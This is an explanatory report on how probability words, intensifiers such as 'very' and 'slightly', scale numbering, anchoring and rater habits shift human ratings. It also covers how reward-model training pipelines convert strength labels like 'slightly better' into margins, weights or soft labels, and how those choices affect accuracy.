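Two phrases can stand for similar probabilities and still leave people with different impressions. Teigen (2025) describes asking people about a lottery with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete "it is possible to win…", 80% wrote $1,000. They wrote $1,000 again when then asked to complete "it is almost impossible to win…". The chance of winning $1,000 was the same in both sentences, but the first draws attention to winning and the second to not winning.

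Probability phrases differ in what psychologists call directionality. Positive phrases such as "a chance", "possible" and "probable" focus on the event happening, while negative ones such as "doubtful", "unlikely" and "not certain" focus on it not happening. Teigen and Brun (2003) found that people rate positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome is good, and that the choice of phrase affects predictions and decisions. In an earlier experiment by Teigen and Brun, people thought a patient should try a cure whose success was "possible" but leaned against one whose success was "uncertain", even when the two words corresponded to the same probability.

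Direction is easy to confuse with probability, because most negative phrases also describe low chances. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) separated the two in an experiment with 597 people from Britain and Ireland. It used a positive phrase, "a chance", which people put at 42% on average, and a negative one, "not completely certain", which they put at 52%. Participants read an analyst's forecast that a share price would rise, rated how likely a rise was, and then rated it again after a second analyst had used the same phrase.

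When a second analyst also said "a chance", people became more confident of a rise, but a second "not completely certain" made them less confident. "Rather likely" and "rather unlikely" followed the same pattern. The change in confidence depended on whether the phrase pointed toward or away from a rise, not on the probability level. If people were translating the phrases into numbers, hearing 42% twice shouldn't make a rise seem more likely than hearing it once, unless they thought the second analyst had new evidence. Even then, two forecasts below 50% might be expected to lower their confidence.

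A repeated forecast of 30–40% also raised people's confidence, but by less than the positive phrases did. An earlier study by Mislavsky and Gaertig had found very little change with numbers.

The choice of phrase can also reflect the speaker's earlier estimate. Teigen and colleagues cite a study in which people more often called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had fallen from 50%. If it had risen from 10%, a phrase such as "a small chance" suited it better. A table that converts both phrases to 0.3 gets the probability right but loses the clue about whether it had risen or fallen.

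### Readers in China and the UK

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, assigns official numeric ranges to its probability words and publishes its reports in six languages. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) tested seven of these terms in English and Chinese without showing people the official ranges. They first compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Jinan, China, then repeated the study with 185 people in parks in the same two cities.

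| IPCC term | Official meaning | Median, Chinese students | Median, Chinese park visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | over 66% | 50% | 50% |

The British readings also tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but less so than the Chinese readings. Excluding the term for an even chance, the British students' answers were on average 32 points away from 50%, and the Chinese students' answers were 20 points away. In the parks, the distances were 24 points for British visitors and 19 for Chinese visitors. But for the two lowest terms, the British visitors gave less extreme readings than the Chinese visitors. One British participant said while thinking aloud that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

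Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students gave all seven terms different values in the official order. Average rankings can therefore be fairly stable across countries even when many individuals fail to separate neighboring terms.

Part of the difference may come from the vocabulary. Six of the seven Chinese terms contain *kěnéng*, the word the IPCC uses for "likely". In a study by Lau and Ranyard, Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for anything from 20% to 95%. In Jinan, the median for "likely" was the same as for "about as likely as not". The IPCC had also translated "unlikely" with a phrase that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students put it at zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation in their comparisons, but they didn't try to separate the effects of language from those of culture. They note that research on accounting standards has found both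 effects.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* reports that readers across 24 countries and 17 languages gave the IPCC's terms values closer to 50% than intended. This suggests that readers in China and the UK differ mainly in how far their values shift toward 50%.

### A rater who says "unlikely" twice

The people in these experiments were patients in imagined scenarios, students, forecasters and members of the public. They weren't rating AI outputs, so applying the findings to raters is an inference.

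Suppose a chatbot recommends a herbal supplement. A rater writes that the reply is "unlikely" to lead to an upset stomach and "unlikely" to lead to liver failure. A developer uses the typical survey value and records 20% for both. Upset stomachs are common and liver failure is rare, so the rater may have been thinking of something like 25% for the first and 2% for the second. If the developer treats liver failure as 100 times as bad as an upset stomach, the expected harm (the probability times the badness) comes out as follows:

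| Harm | Badness | Expected harm at the recorded 20% | Expected harm at the rater's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset stomach | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Liver failure | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The error for the upset stomach is minor, but the recorded value makes the expected harm from liver failure ten times too high.

The error could also go the other way. A rater who thought the chance of liver failure was 40% might write "unlikely" to avoid seeming alarmist, and the recorded value would then be half what it should be. Raters have little reason to be tactful toward a chatbot, but someone may review their work, so they seem more likely to be protecting themselves.

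Asking a second person to interpret the comment doesn't help much. That person may raise the number because liver failure is grave or lower it because it is rare. The base-rate experiments suggest that the adjustment for rarity would be fairly weak for a low word such as "unlikely", but they don't show which adjustment would be larger. A model rater may not be neutral either, since Ulmer and colleagues found that the subject and the conversation heavily influence how commercial language models use such words.

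The rater could have written "a small chance of liver failure" instead. The developer might still record 20%, but the research on direction suggests that a person reading the comment would be more inclined to reject the reply. Translation can also cause errors. If Chinese-speaking raters use *kěnéng* as the people in Jinan read it, a developer who codes it as 70% because the form translates it as "likely" will overstate the typical rater's meaning by 20 points.

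## How do "very", "slightly" and the numbers on a scale shift a rating?

People who see several intensity words together, such as "slightly" and "very", largely agree on their order and give each word a fairly stable value. But adding "very" can make almost no difference when people see only one of the words. Changing only the numbers printed next to the words also affects ratings.

### Adverbs as multipliers

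Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some adverbs multiply the value of the adjective they modify. Cliff returned to the idea in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959). It is now sometimes called Cliff's law, and its formula is short:

value of the phrase = multiplier of the adverb × value of the adjective

An adjective's value is measured from a neutral point, so "good" is positive and "bad" is negative. A multiplier above 1 strengthens the adjective, and one between 0 and 1 weakens it. The multiplier depends only on the adverb, so "very" should have the same multiplier in "very good", "very bad" and "very long".

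Cliff tested the rule on ratings from an earlier study by Mosier, and the results supported it. But the test was partly circular by design, because if the rule held for a number of words, Cliff planned to drop any that broke it from the class of multiplying adverbs.

*Ordering adverbs by their scaling effect on adjective intensity* (Ruppenhofer, Brandes and colleagues, 2015) reports more recent ratings. American online workers used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate 16 adjectives, including "good", "bad", "smart" and "long", both alone and with 14 adverbs. The table gives the average strength of some of these combinations, ignoring whether the adjective was positive or negative. Dividing each score by the plain adjective's score gives an approximate multiplier.

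| Adverb | Average strength (0–100) | Approximate multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| extremely | 91.1 | 1.45 |
| very | 78.6 | 1.25 |
| (no adverb) | 62.7 | 1.00 |
| quite | 59.9 | 0.96 |
| pretty | 52.5 | 0.84 |
| fairly | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| somewhat | 35.9 | 0.57 |
| slightly | 30.5 | 0.49 |
| a little | 26.7 | 0.43 |

Suppose a rater places "bad" at −60. The formula then gives:

- "slightly bad": 0.49 × −60 = −29
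- "very bad": 1.25 × −60 = −75
- "extremely bad": 1.45 × −60 = −87

The step from "slightly bad" to "bad" is 31 points, while the step from "bad" to "very bad" is only 15. A developer who codes the three phrases as −1, −2 and −3 treats the two steps as equal.

The formula also gives wrong results if the developer multiplies the printed number instead of its distance from the neutral point. On a form numbered from 1 to 7, the neutral point is 4. If "bad" is 2, it lies two points below neutral. Multiplying that distance by 1.25 for "very" puts "very bad" 2.5 points below neutral, at 1.5. Multiplying the printed number gives 1.25 × 2 = 2.5, which would make "very bad" better than "bad".

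There is some evidence that an adverb keeps its strength from one phrase to another. *Improving Cross-National Survey Research by Measuring the Intensity of Response Categories* (Smith, 1997) reports a pilot study in which 117 American adults rated survey phrases on a scale from 0 to 20. With one exception, adverbs were about as strong at the negative end as at the positive end. "Strongly agree" averaged 18.8 and "strongly disagree" 1.5, which are 8.8 and 8.5 points from the middle. Adverbs also had similar values whether the scale measured agreement, importance or support.

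### Does "very" really multiply?

The effect of "very" can also be described as addition rather than multiplication. Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, describes a common idea in linguistics that the adverb adds a fixed amount to a threshold. If "tall" means taller than some height, "terribly tall" means taller than that height plus that amount.

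A third possibility is that "very" moves a rating a fraction of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Under Mosteller and Youtz's rule for probability words, "very" roughly halves that distance. Ruppenhofer and colleagues used a similar measure to estimate the strength of adverbs from the star ratings on Amazon reviews, and it reproduced people's ordering of the adverbs better than the other automatic methods they tried.

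The average for "very" in their survey fits all three rules. It is 1.25 times the average for the plain adjective, 16 points above it, and 43% of the way from there to 100. The rules give different answers for weaker and stronger adjectives:

| Strength of the plain adjective | Multiply by 1.25 | Add 16 points | Cover 43% of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 36 | 54 |
| 60 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
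| 90 | 113 | 106 | 94 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for an adjective of average strength. The third rule gives a weak adjective more than twice the value that multiplication does. The first two rules give a strong adjective a value beyond the end of the scale, so a rater who had already used 90 for "terrible" could not show the full effect of "extremely".

*Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers* (Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh, 1995) tested the rule directly by having the same people respond to different phrases, and found that the effects of the adverbs didn't fit multiplication. A table of multipliers is still a reasonable summary of average ratings, but a developer shouldn't rely on it for adjectives that nobody has measured.

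### "Very" on its own

The surveys that found a clear effect for "very" let each person compare it with other adverbs. When researchers give different wordings to different people, the effect often disappears. Nouwen's *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification* cites three studies from the 1990s in which adverbs seemed to add nothing under these conditions. Low's *Intensifiers and Hedges in Questionnaire Items and the Lexical Invisibility Hypothesis* (1996) discusses a stronger claim, made by Wright and two colleagues in 1993, that people don't notice extreme intensity words in most survey questions.

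One explanation is that people judge an adverb by contrast with the alternatives. Smith found evidence of this for whole answer scales. When people rated seven phrases in their natural order, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of", 72% gave them steadily rising values. When the phrases were jumbled, only 37% did. People apparently used the order of the phrases, as well as the words, to judge what each one meant.

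Raters see this contrast when a form lists "slightly better", "better" and "much better" together. But the 1990s studies suggest that if a developer asks one group whether responses are "harmful" and another group whether they are "very harmful", the second group may apply nearly the same standard as the first.

In *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, Bennett and Goodman (2015) suggest that adverbs such as "very" may have no literal meaning of their own. On this view, a listener reasons that anyone who made the extra effort to say "phenomenally expensive" instead of "expensive" must have had a higher price in mind. Longer and rarer adverbs take more effort, so people should interpret them as stronger.

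To test this, Bennett and Goodman asked 30 people to estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described with 40 different adverbs, and analyzed the answers of 29. Longer and rarer adverbs led to higher estimates, and each additional syllable raised the estimated price by about 9%. But length and rarity explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the estimates. Differences between people and between products explained much more.

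Nouwen objects that effort can't be the whole explanation, because an adverb's strength also reflects the word it came from. Adverbs based on negative words, such as "terribly" and "horribly", usually express a high degree, while those based on positive words, such as "pretty" and "fairly", usually express a moderate degree. Nouwen argues that this is because people tend to dislike extremes. A nice day is warm but not too warm, so "nicely warm" suggests a moderate temperature and "horribly warm" a high one. Over time, words like these can lose their original meaning and express only degree.

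### Choosing evenly spaced labels

If a developer plans to code answers as 1, 2 and 3, it helps to choose labels that people see as evenly spaced. Researchers can measure candidate labels in advance and pick a set with roughly equal steps. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) cites Rohrmann's 1978 work among several studies in which the choice of labels changed the distribution of answers.

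In the scores from Ruppenhofer and colleagues, "slightly", no adverb and "very" have average strengths of 30.5, 62.7 and 78.6, so the first step is twice as large as the second. "A little", "pretty" and "very" have strengths of 26.7, 52.5 and 78.6, so both steps are about 26 points, and the distance from neutral to "a little" is about 27. A form that offered "a little bad", "pretty bad" and "very bad" would therefore be much more evenly spaced than one with "slightly bad", "bad" and "very bad".

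Those averages come from American workers and cover 16 adjectives, so the spacing may not hold elsewhere. Smith compared the American results with a German survey and found that the plain German words were stronger. "Agree" averaged 16.1 out of 20, while its German counterpart, *stimme zu*, averaged about 17.5. *Ziemlich*, used to translate "a lot", weakened the phrase instead of strengthening it. Labels that are evenly spaced in English could therefore become uneven in translation.

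Uneven spacing between answers doesn't always affect results much. The five standard answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" had average values of 18.8, 16.0, 9.9, 3.5 and 1.5 in the American study, so the inner steps were more than twice as large as the outer ones. Smith recalculated the correlations among 34 survey questions using these values instead of 1 to 5, and the correlations hardly changed.

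The spacing between answers can change how the average ratings of two responses compare. Suppose one response gets "agree" from two raters on a statement that it is helpful, and another gets "strongly agree" from one rater and "neither agree nor disagree" from the other. The two responses tie if the answers are equally spaced, but with Smith's values the first averages 16.0 and the second 14.4. It isn't clear that these measured values are the right ones to use, because Smith suggests that people may space answers more evenly when they see them as a scale than when they rate each phrase separately.

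A label's position on a scale can change how raters interpret it. Smith cites research by Klockars and Yamagishi on scales that measure one quality from low to high. People using these scales often treat the middle option as average, even when its label is clearly positive or negative. On a form with the options "fair", "good" and "excellent", some raters may choose "good" for a response they consider average.

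The other options on the form matter too. Smith illustrates this with an invented population whose opinions never change:

| Positive options on the form | Share choosing each |
|---|---|
| Completely agree, somewhat agree | 15%, 40% |
| Completely agree, strongly agree | 10%, 45% |
| Completely agree, strongly agree, somewhat agree | 10%, 20%, 25% |
| Strongly agree, somewhat agree | 30%, 25% |

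In every row, 55% of people agree to some extent, but the share of them who choose "strongly agree" ranges from 20% to 45%, depending on the alternatives. Smith adds that some people avoid the last option, however mild its wording, so adding a more extreme label can shift answers to the option that used to be last. If a developer adds "vastly better" above "much better", the meaning of "much better" will therefore probably change too.

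### "Often" compared with what?

Words such as "often", "rarely" and "quite a bit", which survey researchers call vague quantifiers, describe quantities without giving a number. People interpret them relative to what they consider normal for the thing being described. Smith cites work by Schaeffer and by Bradburn and Sudman showing that people who "usually" vote do so about once a year, while people who "usually" dine out do so more than once a week.

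The standard also differs between people. In *How much is 'quite a bit'?*, Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1994) propose that people interpret these words by forming an idea of how most others behave. They ran two experiments about watching television within national surveys. In the first, with 1,028 people, estimates of how much others watched varied with people's own viewing and the habits of their social group. The second, with 1,106 people, extended the finding to vague quantifiers. Two groups can therefore give the same answer, such as "quite a bit", and mean different numbers of hours.

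Suppose two raters review a coding assistant that invents a function name in 5 of every 100 answers. One is used to assistants that do this 20 times in 100 and says the new one "rarely" makes things up. The other is used to a rate of 1 in 100 and says it "often" does. A developer who looks up "rarely" and "often" in a table of average values will record a large disagreement about the assistant, but the raters disagree only about what is normal and may agree on the exact number of errors. The same thing could happen over time if raters come to expect more from AI systems.

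An adjective's meaning also depends on what is being compared. Bennett and Goodman note that the price gap between "expensive" and "very expensive" is far greater for a space station than for a cup of coffee. In one theory they describe, a "very expensive laptop" is one that is expensive even among expensive laptops. If "serious" covers the worst third of errors, "very serious" would cover the worst third of those, or about 11% of all errors. On this theory, a rater who reviews only medical answers may use "very serious" quite differently from one who reviews poems, because they have different errors in mind.

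### The same words with different numbers

Many forms print numbers beside their labels. In 1988, a German polling institute asked a sample of 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw a ladder with 11 steps, running from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". For some people the steps ran from 0 to 10, and for the others from −5 to +5. Schwarz and colleagues report the results:

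| Answer | Scale from 0 to 10 | Scale from −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the middle step | 14% | 4% |
| On the middle step (5 or 0) | 20% | 9% |
| Above the middle step | 63% | 85% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |
| Average, with both scales coded 0 to 10 | 6.4 | 7.3 |

When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people rated their success at the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% when it ran from −5 to +5. The researchers assigned the scales at random, so the two groups should have been about equally successful.

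Schwarz and colleagues think that people used the numbers to work out what the labels meant. "Not at all successful" could mean that someone has had no notable successes, as a 0 suggests, or that the person has failed, as a −5 suggests. Someone who has had neither successes nor failures might choose a low number on a scale that starts at 0 and a middle number on one that starts at −5.

Dislike of giving oneself a negative score doesn't seem to be the main reason for the effect. Schwarz and colleagues had 101 students answer an anonymous questionnaire about either themselves or their parents. If embarrassment were the main cause, the effect should have been weaker for parents, but it wasn't significantly different. Students rated their own success at 6.0 on the first scale and 7.4 on the second, and their parents' success at 7.0 and 8.1. The same thing happened when they rated how happy their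 own or their parents' childhood had been.

In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's rating of satisfaction with their own health. The rating was on the second-lowest step of the scale, which was numbered 1 for some students and −4 for others. Students who saw the 1 guessed that the person had made an average of 1.0 doctor visits in the past month, while those who saw the −4 guessed 2.2. The sample was very small, but the result supports the idea that the numbers change what an answer means, since the students had no reason to be embarrassed about somebody else's health. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* reports that the original effect also appeared when people in two German cities rated six politicians by telephone or by mail.

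Smith's American study found a related pattern when the scale's words changed instead of its numbers. People rated 15 phrases about importance on one scale that ended in "not at all important" and another that ended in "extremely unimportant". Thirteen scored somewhat higher on the second scale, apparently because people considered "unimportant" more negative than a lack of importance.

Treating the two kinds of scale as interchangeable can distort AI ratings. A developer might combine two datasets by adding 5 to every rating on the −5 to +5 scale. In the German survey, that would have created a 0.9-point difference between two groups that had no reason to differ. Schwarz and colleagues recommend negative numbers when a scale runs between two opposites, and numbers from zero upwards when it measures how much of one quality is present. By this reasoning, −3 to +3 suits a comparison in which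 either response can win, and a scale from 0 suits a rating of how much useful detail a response contains.

### Starting values, earlier scores and round numbers

The Schwarz experiment changed the meaning of the labels, but a displayed number, range or starting value can also pull a person's answer toward it by giving them a place to start. This effect is called numeric anchoring. In health surveys, for example, people report doing something less often when the answer options list low frequencies than when they list high ones. One likely reason is that they assume the middle of the list is typical.

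A slider's starting position can become an anchor that pulls ratings toward it. Suppose a rater thinks a response deserves 80 out of 100 but moves the slider only 80% of the way there. The rater will record 74 if the slider starts at 50, and 64 if it starts at 0. A response the rater thinks deserves 40 would get 42 or 32. Both starting points preserve the order of the two responses, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32, and scores from forms with different starting points are no longer comparable. The 80% figure is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real effect by assigning starting points at random.

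Scores that a rater has already seen can have the same effect. If a form shows a model rater's score of 8, a person who would have chosen 4 might move a quarter of the way towards it and record 5. The person and the model will then seem to agree more closely than they do. A rater's own earlier scores can also act as anchors, which is one reason to shuffle the responses.

People also prefer certain numbers. In the German survey, 20% of those using the scale from 0 to 10 chose 5, while 7% chose 4 and 14% chose 6. Kucharski's quiz takers favored round numbers too. Because of this clustering, called heaping, a scale from 0 to 100 has fewer than 101 distinct levels in practice, and a small change of opinion may leave a rating unchanged or move it by 10 points.

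It is less clear how many points a scale should have. Schwarz and colleagues say the usual recommendation is seven, plus or minus two, and cite research that found scales more reliable when every point was labeled than when only the ends were. Other researchers have found that people rate computer-generated language more consistently on finer scales. More points let raters record smaller differences, but only if they can notice those differences.

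### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 and 100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of numbers on a scale affects how well people and model raters agree. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and six language models scored the same items. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and general questions. To reduce anchoring, the researchers shuffled the items and left about a week between sessions that used different scales.

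They mainly used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version of the ICC falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores than another. They also calculated the average gap between the human and model scores as a percentage of the scale's range.

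| Scale | Agreement within the human panel | Agreement within the model panel | Agreement between the two panels | Average gap between the two panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

People and models agreed best on the scale from 0 to 5 and worst on the one from 0 to 10. The figures within each panel look very high because they describe the average of all its members, which cancels out many individual differences. For a single person, the same figures imply an ICC of about 0.65 on the first scale, 0.57 on the second and 0.63 on the third. Most training data has far fewer than 12 raters per item, so these lower figures are a better guide to what a developer can expect.

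The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, a difference of only 0.013 in ICC between the two panels. When the researchers changed the randomness setting of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78. The best scale also depended on the task. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 was better for sentence similarity and 0–10 for general questions.

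The poor result for 0–10 came largely from the men. Their agreement with the models was 0.84 on the 0–5 scale, 0.75 on 0–10 and 0.83 on 0–100, while the women's figures were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.82. With only six people in each group, one or two unusual raters could account for much of this difference. Li and colleagues warn that the raters, all graduate students, don't represent the people who produce many large datasets.

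The results are more worrying for developers who use model raters on open-ended tasks. If a model only stretched its judgments to fit each scale, its scores would match almost perfectly after conversion to a common range. They nearly did for sentence similarity and toxicity, with an average ICC of about 0.95 across the three scales. For general questions, the average fell to 0.74, and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, reached only 0.48. Changing the range therefore changed which answers this model preferred, or by how much. All six models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may be more consistent.

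Li and colleagues changed the range of numbers but kept the wording of the criteria the same, so they didn't test whether "good" or "slightly better" means something different on another scale. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater using 0–5 could answer 3.7, which means the study doesn't show whether six options work better than eleven. Closer agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings were more accurate, since people and models can share the same mistakes.

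### Raters' habits

Raters have response styles, which are tendencies to favor certain answers whatever the question is about. Some prefer the ends of the scale, some prefer the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement.

Suppose four raters have the same opinion of three responses but use a five-point scale differently:

| Rater | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Gap between best and worst |
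|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong habit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Prefers extremes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Prefers the middle | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Strict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The strict rater gives lower scores throughout, but the gap between the best and worst responses is the same as for the rater with no strong habit. Statistical models can often estimate this strictness and remove it. A preference for extremes or for the middle is harder to correct because it changes the gaps. If a developer uses the gap as the margin in training, the scores of the rater who prefers extremes will produce a margin four times as large as those of the rater who prefers the middle, although the two raters have the same opinion. The rater who prefers the middle has also given two different responses the same score, and no later adjustment to that rater's scores can recover the difference.

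The same habits affect strength labels. A rater who prefers extremes has a lower threshold for strong words and may choose "much better" where another rater chooses "better".

Some raters tend to agree with any statement a form asks them to judge. Such a rater might choose 4 out of 5 for both "this answer is accurate" and "this answer is inaccurate". If the form includes only the first statement, the answer will seem fairly accurate. If it includes both, the developer can reverse the second score to 2 and average the two, which gives a neutral 3. That removes the effect of the tendency but leaves the developer with no useful information about the answer. Asking which of two responses is better avoids the problem, because there is no statement to agree with.

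A developer can't tell from one rater's scores alone whether that person has a response style. Someone who gives many 5s may favor high scores or may have reviewed unusually good responses. To distinguish the two, the developer needs several raters to score the same responses, as Li and colleagues' 12 students did.

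## What numbers do training pipelines give to "slightly better" and "probably"?

Developers who keep strength labels usually give them small whole numbers or round probabilities. Different schemes have assigned "slightly better" a value of 1, 1/3 or 0.75, and some developers discard it. The effect also depends on how the value is used, because subtracting 3 from the reward gap does something different from multiplying the loss by 3.

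### The translation tables

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters picked the better of two responses and chose one of four levels for how much better it was. Meta turned these levels into margins and tested two sets, one with larger margins than the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA researchers instead multiplied each pair's loss by a weight, which Afsharrad and colleagues list as 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft labels to a 2024 Apple paper by Gunter and colleagues, and give the probabilities in the last column as an example of such labels.

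| Verdict | Larger margin | Smaller margin | Weight | Soft label (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | none | 0.65 |

Most developers, according to Lambert, avoid the choice by binarizing the label, which means keeping only which response won.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) names UltraRM as another reward model trained with margins and gives a general formula in which an adjustable coefficient multiplies the margin. A developer who uses margins therefore chooses both how far apart to set the margins for different words and how much to scale them all.

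### What each number does to the loss

Let g be the reward gap, the preferred response's score minus the other's, and let s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the Bradley-Terry formula. Training changes the scores to lower the loss. The "push" below is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. A pair with a larger push has more influence on training at that moment, and a negative push narrows the gap.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Push on the gap |
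|---|---|---|
| Binary label | −log s(g) | 1 − s(g) |
| Margin m | −log s(g − m) | 1 − s(g − m) |
| Weight w | −w log s(g) | w × (1 − s(g)) |
| Soft label p | −p log s(g) − (1 − p) log s(−g) | p − s(g) |

A margin shifts the whole loss curve to the right. With a binary label, the push to widen the gap between the two scores is 0.5 when the scores are equal. With a margin of 3, the push is still 0.5 when the gap reaches 3, where the formula already predicts that 95% of raters would agree. The push weakens beyond the margin but never stops, so the margin isn't a target.

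Once the gap between the two responses' reward scores is well above the margin m, the training push to widen it is about e^m times as strong as with a binary label. At that stage, margins of 1, 2 and 3 act like weights of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so evenly spaced margins can have very unequal effects. The absolute size of the margins also matters, so the two sets in Llama 2 produce different losses even though they have the same proportions.

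A weight changes how much the pair counts without moving the curve. Weights affect the reward model's final scores only when pairs conflict or the model can't fit every pair separately. The best-fitting scores depend only on the proportions between weights, so weights of 6, 4 and 2 would give the same best-fitting scores as 3, 2 and 1.

A soft label sets a target gap of log(p / (1 − p)), where s(g) equals p and the push is zero. The four example probabilities give target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the gap grows beyond its target, training shrinks it.

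Those probabilities are 10 points apart, but the target gaps are unevenly spaced. The target gap increases by 1.21 from "better" to "significantly better", about two and a half times the increase from "negligibly better" to "slightly better". A developer who switched from margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these soft labels would also change the assumed distances between the words.

A target of 0.75 for "slightly better" also implies that one rater in four would prefer the other response. That may be reasonable for two similar poems, but not for two answers that differ only by a typo.

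### A weak verdict and a strong one

Suppose a reward model trains on two pairs. A rater called the winner "slightly better" in one and "significantly better" in the other. The table shows the push on each pair at reward gaps of 0 and 2, using the larger margins, the weights and the example soft labels from above.

| Method | Slightly better, gap 0 | Significantly better, gap 0 | Slightly better, gap 2 | Significantly better, gap 2 |
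|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin (1 or 3) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight (1 or 3) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft label (0.75 or 0.95) | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.07 |

With weights, the strong verdict always counts three times as much as the weak one. With margins, it counts 1.3 times as much at the start, 2.7 times as much when both gaps are 2, and up to 7.4 times as much later. With soft labels, at a gap of 2, the weak verdict pushes the gap down toward its target of 1.10, while the strong verdict pushes it up toward 2.94.

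The methods can even disagree about which response is better. Suppose three raters compare responses A and B. Two call A "slightly better", and the third calls B "significantly better". If the reward model sees only these three verdicts, the scores that minimize the loss are as follows:

| Method | A's score minus B's | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 0.69 | 67% |
| Margin | 1.03 | 74% |
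| Weight | −0.41 | 40% |
| Soft label | 0.07 | 52% |

With binary labels, A wins by two votes to one. With weights, B wins by 3 to 2. With soft labels, the probabilities that the three verdicts give to A (0.75, 0.75 and 0.05) average about 0.52, which is nearly a tie.

Margins put A further ahead than binary labels do, which is surprising because they are meant to give strong preferences more effect. This happens because one pair's push can't exceed 1, however large its margin is. When the scores are equal, the two weak verdicts push with a combined force of 1.46 and the strong one with 0.95.

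None of these answers is correct in general. B should win if the third rater noticed a dangerous error in A, but A probably should win if that rater just uses strong words freely.

### What happened to accuracy

The original reports tested these choices on reward models from 2023 and 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest. *Llama 2* trained a reward model on more than a million comparisons, then checked how often the model scored the preferred response higher on helpfulness comparisons it hadn't seen.

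| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Smaller margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Larger margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The larger margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the closest ones. Either set of margins raised average accuracy by about half a point. Accuracy differed far more between labels. Even without a margin, it fell from 79.1% on "significantly better" pairs to 54.5% on the weakest ones, so the words do indicate how predictable a preference is.

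Accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order, not whether the gaps between them are the right size, which is what a margin is supposed to ensure. The developers found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and that the larger set of margins did this more. They recommended work on calibrating rewards, because the reinforcement learning that follows can be sensitive to such shifts.

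Raters also chose "negligibly better or unsure" more often as the chat models improved. That verdict had a margin of 0, so a growing share of the data received no margin. In the final human evaluation, raters used a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the report gives only wins, ties and losses.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tested its reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of how often reward models pick the better response. Weighting the loss by preference strength gave a score of 92.7%, higher than using binary labels (91.5%) or margins. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings, without using the comparisons, scored 93.0%. Training that model further on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7%, so the ratings and comparisons seem to have contained partly different information.

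Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the amount of training data grew. Raters still chose among four strength labels, the lowest being "marginally better", but Meta trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better".

This gives the top two words a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. It avoids deciding how much stronger "significantly better" is than "better", but which comparisons count now depends on where a rater draws the line between "better" and "slightly better". A rater who uses strong words sparingly has less influence on the final model than one who uses them freely.

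Afsharrad and colleagues later compared margins, weights and soft labels on the same data, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are their average scores on RewardBench:

| Training data and model | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
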